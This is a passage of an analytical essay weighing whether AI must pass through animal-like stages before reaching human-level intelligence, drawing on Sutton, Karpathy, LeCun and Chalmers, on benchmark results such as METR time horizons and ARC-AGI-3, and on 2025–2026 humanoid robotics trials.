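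Sutton instead proposes an agent that learns a policy, an estimate of future reward, a way of keeping track of its current situation, and a model of what each action will lead to. A rise in estimated future reward acts as a reward, so the agent can learn long before it reaches its goal, for example when it takes an opponent's piece in chess. Sutton thinks the same mechanism could guide someone through ten years of building a company. Karpathy is unconvinced and suspects that people use something other than reinforcement learning over such long periods.

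Sutton's best-known claim in the interview is that understanding a squirrel would take us "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, since language is only a thin layer on top. His reasons were that people were animals before they had language, and that animals learn by prediction and trial and error, never from examples of the right movement. Patel answered that no squirrel can go to the moon, and that people learn skills such as seal hunting by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed that culture matters but called it a small addition to basic learning.

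The similarity between human and squirrel minds does not show that the step from one to the other is small. Even if 90% of a human mind works like a squirrel's, the other 10% could be the hardest part to build, or the easiest to get from text. The same objection applies to the similar claim by Zador and colleagues.

### Oak Lab

In 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, they want to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

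In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton is more generous to LLMs than he was a year earlier. He calls them an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimates that skilled use of language is 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He now describes LLMs as both a positive and a negative example of the Bitter Lesson, because they allowed enormous growth in computing but the supply of human text will limit them.

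Laboratories hope to get past this limit with synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton calls this a big mistake. He and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation. Javed's example is a drone that steers by echolocation, like a bat. Engineers would have to understand echolocation to generate useful training data for the drone, but not if it learned from its own flights. When the interviewer objected that some self-driving cars had learned mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulation. This shows that the method takes a lot of human work, but not that it fails.

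Oak Lab's main technical problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys what it already knew. Ordinary training changes every weight wᵢ by the same multiple, α, of its effect on the error E. Sutton wants the network to learn a separate multiple for each weight:

Δwᵢ = −αᵢ ∂E/∂wᵢ

Weights that hold established knowledge would get a tiny αᵢ and hardly move. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network tends to lose the variety it started with. The Next Web reports that in Oak Lab's own tests, such a method picked out real patterns where standard training fitted noise. However, these tests evaluated a learning rule, and no one has yet used it to build an agent with anything like a squirrel's abilities.

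Sutton and Javed both leave room for pretraining. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that existing knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked if the model kept learning afterwards. This is an argument for giving AI an ability that animals have, continual learning, rather than for building animal-level intelligence first. But Javed does not think his methods would work on an existing LLM, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start of training.

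### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, replied to Sutton in October 2025. He thinks AlphaZero and animals, the two examples people usually offer, are weak evidence that a machine could learn everything from experience. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi without human games, but Go is a simple, closed world compared with reality, and animals don't start from nothing.

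Karpathy gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't learn to do that so quickly if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. Evolution has already built most of the ability into it. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they need another way to give billions of weights a useful starting point. The one they have is pretraining on internet documents, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

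Patel questioned this analogy in a second interview, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). The genome is far too small to hold a brain's connections, so evolution seems to supply a way of learning, while pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining gives a model both facts and general procedures, including the ability to learn from examples in its instructions without changing its weights. He thinks the facts may even be a hindrance because models rely on them too much, so he would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

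The zebra example is a good answer to Sutton, because an animal's quick learning doesn't show that learning from scratch is practical if the animal never learned from scratch. The example gives less support to the direct route, because pretraining on documents supplies abilities quite different from those a zebra inherits.

Karpathy accepts this difference. He writes that today's systems are imperfect copies of humanity, distilled from its documents, and are more like ghosts than animals. He thinks developers might gradually make them more like animals by adding curiosity, play and continual learning. The systems might also stay permanently different and still change the world, and ghosts would then be to animals as planes are to birds. He is very uncertain about both possibilities, and in the interview he estimated that useful, employee-like AI agents were about ten years away.

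### Imitation as a starting point

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation can prepare a system to learn from experience, so the two are not rivals. A short calculation shows why this preparation might be necessary. Suppose a task takes 20 correct actions in a row, with ten options each time, and the learner gets a reward only at the end. A learner that acts at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward to learn from. If imitation has taught it to choose correctly 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 87 attempts (0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%).

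Karpathy told Patel that he ran into this problem at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The agent learned almost nothing because random clicking so rarely earned a reward. Developers now build such agents on top of an LLM, and these agents work much better.

Rewards carry little information even when they arrive. A learner that succeeds 1.2% of the time gets, on average, less than a tenth of a bit of information from finding out whether it succeeded, though the attempt may be tens of thousands of words long. Patel concedes that animals learn far more from each experience, because they also learn from everything they see along the way. He thinks LLMs need something similar and is unsure whether developers can add it.

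Sutton told Patel that one could start with human knowledge and then switch to a method that scales, but that in practice researchers have become locked into the human knowledge and lost to those who did without it. Both men cite Go. The first AlphaGo learned from human games before playing against itself, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, David Silver and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and beat that version 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so a fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same design but started from human games and used some hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11.

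This suggests that human games were a slight handicap in the long run, though the hand-made features might have been to blame. It also supports Patel, since Master learned from human data and still became far better than any person, winning all 60 of its online games against professionals. Go is an easy case for starting from nothing, because every game ends with a winner, so even two random players produce a reward. Programming is harder to learn this way, because random typing almost never produces a working program.

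Patel borrows an analogy from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared training text to fossil fuel. The supply is limited, but an economy that burned coal could go on to build solar panels. Patel thinks the first human-level AI may well begin with imitation and that its successors will almost certainly follow Sutton's ideas. On that view, AI would learn to write before it gained a squirrel's ability to learn continually.

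### How much a four-year-old sees

LeCun objects that text contains too little data, compared with what a child takes in through its eyes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he put an LLM's training text at about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and he assumed that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes per second:

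16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This is nearly 60 times as much as the text. By 2026 he had changed both figures to about 10¹⁴ bytes, now counting all the text on the internet against a four-year-old's visual input, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The new figure for vision is more plausible. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, which comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes for two eyes over 16,000 hours.

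The result reverses if we count words instead of bytes, even if we assume a child hears 105 million words in four years, an estimate *AI Learning Efficiency* calls ludicrously high.

| Comparison | Child by age 4 | Training text | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes seen | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | Child, by about 58 times |
| LeCun, 2026 | 10¹⁴ bytes seen | 10¹⁴ bytes | About equal |
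| Words | 1.05 × 10⁸ heard | 7.5 × 10¹² | Text, by about 71,000 times |

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. At LeCun's original rate, a child who looked at a blank wall for an hour would take in 72 gigabytes, more than all the words in the English Wikipedia. LeCun accepts that video is highly redundant but replies, according to the data scientist Tho Le in *Model Distillation* (2025), that this kind of learning needs redundancy. LeCun is partly right, because a network can learn to predict the next moment of a video only if it resembles the last one, and by doing so the network may learn that objects persist. But once it has learned that, another thousand hours of video showing the same thing will teach it very little.

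Blind people provide a better test of whether intelligence requires vision than arithmetic about data does. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests including them in the same comparison. People blind from birth receive none of the visual data that LeCun counts and can still have normal human intelligence, so vision can't be indispensable.

That work also points out that many models train on pictures as well as text. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained a version of V-JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. The network did not come to understand the world as a four-year-old does, so the difference must come partly from how a child learns, or from the child's ability to choose where to look and to pick things up.

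LeCun has a better argument, about what the data cover. Much of what a child knows about falling bottles and spilled water is never written down, no matter how much text there is. He wants machines to learn it from video by predicting a simplified description of what comes next, one that omits unpredictable details such as the path of each drop. If he is right, text alone is the wrong material for learning about the physical world, but that doesn't mean a machine must learn about falling bottles before it learns algebra.

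### Past human level

A machine that reached human level might not stay there for long. Chalmers (2010) uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His argument that AI would lead to AI+ depends on his "extension premise", which is that people will produce human-level AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.

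Not every method is extendible. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain more accurately also can't take the copy beyond that brain's level, though the copy could run faster. Chalmers thinks machine learning and artificial evolution would be extendible, because neither is tied specifically to the human level.

Digital machines would have other advantages, whichever route led to them:

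- **Speed.** LeCun calculates that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through 10¹³ tokens. Developers train a model on that much in months.
- **Copying.** Developers can copy what one machine has learned into the next, which Sutton told Patel would matter much more than learning from people.
- **Memory.** People can keep only a handful of separate items in mind at once, while an LLM can work with the full text of a book.

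Each advantage has a limit. Thinking faster doesn't speed up physical processes, such as the growth of a seedling. Copies that learn different things may be hard to merge, and Sutton warns that a mind that absorbs what another has learned might also absorb something that takes it over. Karpathy told Patel that a model has only a "hazy recollection" of its training text, so its exact memory covers only the text in its current context.

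Self-improvement could matter more than any of these. If people can build AI+, then AI+ should be able to build something better still, because it is better at design than people are. Chalmers recognises that this works only if gains in intelligence keep producing similar gains in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each generation is 10% better than the last, ten generations multiply the starting level by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If each gain is only half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. His premises do not establish which pattern is more likely.

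### Whether human data sets a ceiling

Learning from human text may not be an extendible method in Chalmers's sense. A perfect predictor of human writing would also reproduce human mistakes, so more data and computing power might bring a model closer to human level but not past it.

A predictor can still do better than the people it learned from. Suppose 60% of chess players choose the right move in some position and the rest choose various wrong ones. A model that learns these proportions and always plays the most popular move will get that position right every time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at a rating of about 1,500 when they made it choose its most probable moves. A similar network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. Choosing the most popular move avoids mistakes that people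 make individually, but not those that most of them share.

Some text is also harder to predict than to write, a point Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) made about predictors in general. For example, an author can multiply two large primes and then print the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a reader has to factorise the product, which is much harder than multiplying. So the training task of predicting text can require more than human ability, although a model may never get good enough at it for this to matter.

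Sutton doubts that imitation can lead to discovery. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his June 2026 argument that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs. Verifiable rewards partly answer this objection. They come from an automatic check, such as running a program or comparing an answer with the correct one. Because the check replaces the human example, the system can learn from a solution that no person has written. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time, it has a 99% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, and training on the successes makes them more common. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised a pretrained model's score on a mathematics competition from 16% to 71%.

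Such training might only bring out abilities the model already had. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, given hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with rewards. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), at NVIDIA, trained for much longer and reported that their model solved some problems the original never did. So whether the training adds new abilities seems to depend partly on how long it lasts.

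Self-play could supply an endless series of new problems. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that he had seen no convincing equivalent for LLMs, and suggested having one model set problems for another. A few months earlier, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had tried something similar with a model that wrote its own programming problems, solved them and checked the answers by running the code. It matched or outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people, but it too had first been trained on human text.

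These methods need a check that is quick, easy to run and hard to cheat. Mathematics, programming and Go have one. But a new drug needs a trial that takes years, and nobody can run a program to find out whether a peace treaty will last. In such fields a machine would have to learn from what actually happens, as Sutton says, and it could learn only as fast as events unfold.

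## What current systems and robots can and cannot do

If reasoning depends on animal abilities, systems trained mostly on text should have stopped improving at some point in the past two years, most likely on long or unfamiliar tasks. If text supplies most of what reasoning needs, they should have kept improving at abstract work but stayed weak at skills that nobody writes down.

### Long tasks and hard mathematics

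METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, then gives the same tasks to the model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

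Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and k determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, reached about 12 hours. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, at at least 16 hours and warned that it cannot reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

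A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of all 12-hour tasks. In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that a model's 80% horizon was only about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, which implies a logistic success curve with a steepness, k, of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time at three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only at tasks of about five minutes. The five-minute figure extrapolates well beyond the data, but it shows that a model with a long horizon may be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

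Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. Between these results, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the 2025 model had solved all of them, its true score would have been below 50%.

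### Learning an unfamiliar game

A model can prepare for new mathematics problems by reading mathematics. Reading gives little help with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026. According to The Decoder, the player gets no instructions and no hint of the goal. The player has to try the controls, work out the rules from what happens, guess what counts as winning and then plan a series of moves. The games require only core knowledge, such as a basic grasp of objects and space, which babies and many animals seem to have.

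An animal in a new place has much the same problem. Nobody tells a rat that pressing a lever releases food, so it has to find out by acting. Sutton's criticism that LLMs copy people instead of learning from experience suggests they should fail at such games, and at first they did. The best score in March 2026 was 0.50%, although people had solved all 135 games. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

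By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. With the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets long. Across OpenAI's settings for how much the model reasons, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and at least 96.7% with the adapter. Its lower scores therefore seem to have come mostly from a poor record of its own reasoning, not an inability to work out the games.

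Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play, and with the adapter Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. That median includes only people who finished the level, so it is a fairly demanding standard. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error than people, even once they could win.

Astra did not play much like an animal. It kept notes in its own terse code, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote one to find routes in a maze-like game, then added others to deal with guards and patrols. Rats learn mazes without programming, so Astra was using a very recent ability in place of a much older one. This suggests that a machine may not need every animal ability if it has a substitute.

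But the games are far simpler than a rat's surroundings. Nothing happens until the player moves, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. Some of the games are public, so developers may have trained models on similar ones. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Still, the result shows that a system first trained on human text can learn by acting, at least in a small, orderly world.

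### Limits that animals do and do not share

Playing a game does not change Astra's weights, and Astra keeps nothing afterwards unless someone saves its notes. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once they are in use, and that developers have "outsourced" learning to human experts, who collect new data and build a new model. Astra can learn some things within a game, so "nothing" is too strong there, but it is accurate for lasting learning. They connect this limit to failures in practice. Real surroundings keep changing and always contain cases missing from the training data, so a larger training set cannot cover them all.

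Animals can keep learning without anyone retraining them. A scrub jay, for example, keeps track of its food stores. Developers can give a model a file for keeping notes, but notes are better for facts than for skills such as riding a bicycle, which people don't learn by writing themselves instructions.

The uneven reliability of current models is harder to classify. Animals are extremely reliable at everyday tasks, since a squirrel that fell on one jump in a hundred would not live long. Outside those tasks, they can be as erratic as any model. An animal in its own habitat would therefore not have this shortcoming, but no separate animal skill would obviously fix it in models.

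AI models struggle with open-ended research, a difficulty that has no counterpart in animals. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and developers have since released stronger models. A supporter of the stepwise route might say that the agents judged badly because they had never lived with the consequences of their decisions, but nobody has tested that explanation.

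### Brooks on touch

For robots, Brooks makes the most detailed argument for a long delay. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) criticises companies such as Tesla and Figure, which film people using their hands and train humanoid robots on the videos. The companies hope that learning from large datasets will work for dexterity as it did for speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that in all three fields, engineers first put the raw signal into a form suitable for learning. Speech systems, for example, divide sound into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible over long distances. People have never had comparable ways to record, store and replay touch, so engineers do not know what form of touch data to give a machine.

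Touch matters because much of the information needed to handle objects cannot be seen. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fails to pick up a match from the table, fumbles with another and takes about four times as long.

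But she does light it, if slowly, using her sight, the feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice. The videos are therefore better evidence that a robot without touch will be clumsy than that it cannot learn.

Brooks's second objection is that the robots learn the wrong thing. Their training produces a policy that maps sensor readings directly to the next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) adds that current training largely ignores forces and inertia, treating robots like video game characters. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it does not build humanoids. He also has unusual experience, because an earlier company of his sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies.

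### Brooks's dated forecasts

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every January since. Most give the earliest year he thinks something could happen.

| Forecast | Earliest date | Brooks's view in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory robot that takes a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 | Nobody has shown one |
| Laboratory robot that finds its way around almost any US home | 2026 | None can cope with clutter and a single step |
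| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | 2030 | Very slow progress with jointed fingers |
| AI at the level of a mouse, with a continuing existence | 2030 | No change |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | No change |
| Robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | After 2050 | No change |

Brooks uses "a continuing existence" to mean that days don't repeat, as they now do for an AI system. Dupoux and colleagues say something close to this is missing. Brooks thinks the dog-like robot is much harder to build than most people imagine.

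He judges that he has been slightly too optimistic overall. That is a good record, but forecasts of this kind are hard to get wrong in a field that moves slowly, because a prediction that something will not happen before 2048 fails only if it happens earlier. Some of his forecasts are also vague. A robot might seem faithful to its owner without having much of a dog's intelligence. He also doesn't specify how good a robot hand would have to be to refute his newer forecast that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

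The list follows the stepwise order from mouse to dog to child, but that order can miss major advances. In 2018 Brooks correctly predicted that the next big advance in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, but he did not foresee that it would be language models.

### Chores without a sense of touch

In September 2025, Benjie Holson proposed 15 everyday tasks as an Olympics for humanoid robots, including unlocking a door with a key, spreading peanut butter and hanging up a shirt. His colleague Brooks cited the list to show how little robots can do. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15.

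In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested a network that turns images and instructions into movements. The company had already trained the network on a large and varied collection of robot data, and then gave it demonstrations of each task, usually less than nine hours' worth. The network's average success rate was 52%. A model trained on pictures and text, without the general robot training, never completed a task.

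Holson had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but these robots had none. Cameras close to the fingers showed how the rubber, the knife or the bread bent, and the network apparently judged the force from the bending. This is good evidence that Brooks overestimated how much these tasks depend on touch data. It does not refute his wider argument, because the robots had simple grippers instead of humanlike hands and learned from people operating them remotely, not from videos of people.

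The robots were also unreliable. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make one fail, and that each step towards more general skill seems to take about ten times as much data. He nevertheless now estimates that useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

### Unfamiliar homes

A stricter test is to put a robot to work in a place it has never seen, and several groups tried this in 2026. *Apple umieścił Maca mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (Spider's Web, 2026) describes HALO, Apple's system for controlling a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Apple trained HALO on about 300 hours of movement in 1,000 computer-generated homes. In unfamiliar real interiors, the robot then had to find a chair and sit on it, squeeze through a half-open door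 or crawl under a table.

According to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure tested its own humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. The company counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *HEIR* (2026), an independent test, found that freely available robot models mostly failed in ordinary household scenes, so the researchers trained them further before scoring them on 20 tasks that involved picking things up and putting them down. By contrast, *RxBrain* (2026) reports 100 trials of each of three tasks that the robot had been trained to do.

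| System | Test | Success | Training for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | Moving about in unfamiliar interiors, 360 trials | 91% | None in those places |
| Helix 2.5 (Figure) | Whole chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | None in those homes |
| Lingbot-VLA2, best in the outside test | Picking up and placing objects, 60 trials | 68% | Further training on household data |
| π0.5 in the outside test | The same 60 trials | 37% | Further training on household data |
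| RxBrain | Three known tasks, 300 trials | 87% | Trained on those tasks |
| π0.5 in the RxBrain test | The same three tasks | 82% | Trained on those tasks |

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded 82% of the time in one test and 37% in the other, so a success rate depends at least as much on the task as on the robot. Failures also add up over a day. A robot that succeeds at 91% of its jobs would complete ten in a row about 39% of the time, and one that succeeds at 56% would do so about 0.3% of the time.

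Figure's result is the most relevant to Brooks, who had criticised the company's plan to train on videos of everyday human behaviour. Salvador reports that without its human-behaviour dataset, Figure's model completed only 9% of the trials. If the company's figures are right, such data helped a great deal. But folding towels and making beds take little force or precision, so they are among the chores for which Brooks and Holson would least expect a robot to need touch.

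Physical Intelligence's next model made some progress with new tasks as well as new places. *π0.7* (2026) describes an attempt to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot did part of the job after a few false starts and did much better when a person talked it through each step. BusinessGhana reports that success in an early air-fryer experiment rose from 5% to 95% after the researchers spent half an hour improving the wording of their explanation.

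The same model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, though none of its training data showed those arms folding laundry. The Decoder reports that it succeeded 80% of the time. In Physical Intelligence's comparison, people with an average of 375 hours' practice operating robots by remote control did about as well on their first attempts with the same arms. The experiment is one of the better signs that a robot can adapt a skill to a new body, as an animal does when it grows or is injured.

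### How much people still help

Commercial robots depend on people more than you would guess from their success rates. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes NEO, 1X's humanoid home robot, which does basic chores on its own. For unfamiliar chores, the owner can book a session with an employee who steers it through a virtual-reality headset. In an early press trial, a person controlled NEO throughout, and it still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. On Physical Intelligence's site, a business that uses the developer's models to pack orders reports steady gains in speed and success, but it still has a team that intervenes remotely.

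*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a San Francisco company was offering house cleaning by humanoids. The offer does not show how often the robots succeed without help. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* claims that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of human hands. If this refers to skill, it contradicts Brooks. The article also says that making a robot do something once is much easier than making it do the same thing hundreds of times a day for years.

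### Language models in charge of a body

Some researchers have used a general language model to control a robot instead of training a special network. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected Astra to a humanoid with a memory for places and ready-made skills, such as walking to a spot, picking something up and opening a drawer. In a kitchen it had never seen, the robot gathered bags of coffee, threw away cartons that had gone bad and fetched medicine that was out of view. These are only two demonstrations, so they don't establish how often the robot succeeds. They also reverse the evolutionary order, since the reasoning came from a model already trained mostly on other things, and the researchers added the bodily skills afterwards.

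Current systems looked less capable in a test that the company Artificial Analysis published in November 2026. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine language models wrote programs to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. All nine got full marks for steering the humanoid around packages in a warehouse. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also played a toy piano and completed 61 of its 100 attempts overall.

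The models did worse at handling objects, so there are now AI systems that can prove theorems but cannot tidy a kitchen. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed only five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials. They managed to lift boxes only by squeezing them between the robot's palms. In an extra experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish they could identify as fragile.

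Some of the failure may come from the controls. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra tried to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. After the experimenters let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. The language models in the Animal-AI arena had similar trouble with their controls, but better controls would not give a model knowledge of how a wet plate slips.

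### A lasting gap or a lag

Posa (2025) writes in *Physical Learning for Robotics* that robots cannot match even a toddler's dexterity and that the gap between abstract AI and physical skill is widening. Moravec's observation has therefore held for about 40 years. But the recent results fit badly with his explanation that natural selection has had longer to perfect abilities that evolved earlier.

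Robots have learned to move about more readily than to handle objects. If older abilities were harder for robots, the reverse should be true, since animals moved about for hundreds of millions of years before primates evolved skilled hands. HALO moves around unfamiliar rooms much more reliably than other robots handle things in them, and the nine language models steered well but grasped badly. At robot games in Beijing in August 2026, some humanoids sprinted at superhuman speeds, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*. Robots still have trouble with movement, though. Speakers at a conference in December 2025 told Fortune that many robots struggled with stairs as well as with picking up a glass of water.

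A shortage of data explains the order better, and this is how Physical Intelligence interprets the paradox. Text contains plenty of mathematics but little about how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan. Walking is fairly easy to simulate, so a robot can get plenty of practice in simulation. Cloth, grease and wet dishes are hard to simulate, and engineers have barely begun to record touch. On this view, the gap should shrink as developers collect the missing data.

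An experiment with π0.5 gives this view some support. Physical Intelligence reports that the full model followed instructions 86% of the time under familiar conditions. Training it without data from other robots placed in many homes cut this to 66%, while training it without pictures and text from the web made no difference. Web data might matter more with unfamiliar objects, but it evidently could not replace physical experience.

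The amount of data is unlikely to fully explain why robots lag behind young children. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that learned from more than 100,000 hours of real robot movement, about six times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. It succeeded at 57% of a set of simulated household chores, a record at the time. Brooks points out that four-year-olds can open doors with handles they have never seen. So either the robot data lacks something a child gets, such as touch, or the child learns more from each hour or starts with more built in. Brooks, Dupoux and Zador would each favour a different explanation.

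Robots have improved quickly since developers began training them on large datasets, and nothing in the results suggests a fixed limit, so the evidence favours a temporary lag. The lag may still be long, because dependable use can come long after a good demonstration. Holson told Scientific American that Waymo's self-driving cars were on the roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024.

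### What remains of the stepwise claim

The strong version, that AI must repeat the stages in order, fits the evidence worst. Models went from solving 5% of a set of research-level problems to nearly all of them in 14 months, and from almost nothing to most of ARC-AGI-3 in six. Defenders of the strong version could have predicted that progress from mathematics would soon stop without animal foundations. Engineers are now adding movement to systems that already reason, the opposite of the order Brooks recommended. No machine has yet reached human level in everything, so the strong version is not strictly refuted, but little evidence still supports it.

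The weak version, that animals are a useful guide, has only modest support. Physical practice helps robots, as it helps animals. But HALO learned in simulated homes and Physical Intelligence's robots learned from human demonstrations, and neither began with a worm's or a fish's abilities. Engineers have also done well by ignoring animal designs. Brooks notes that suction cups are now much better than any jointed robot hand at picking objects from a jumbled pile.

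The middle version, that AI needs the animal competences at some point, is still open. Dexterity supports it only if human-level intelligence includes physical skill. Continual learning supports it better because intellectual work needs it too. A new employee becomes more useful over months by remembering what went wrong and changing how they work. METR's longest tasks take a person hours or days, so they don't measure improvement over months. Researchers could test the claim by giving a model with fixed weights and a file of notes the same office job as a new employee for six months. If the model improved as much as the person, the middle version would lose its best remaining example among cognitive abilities.
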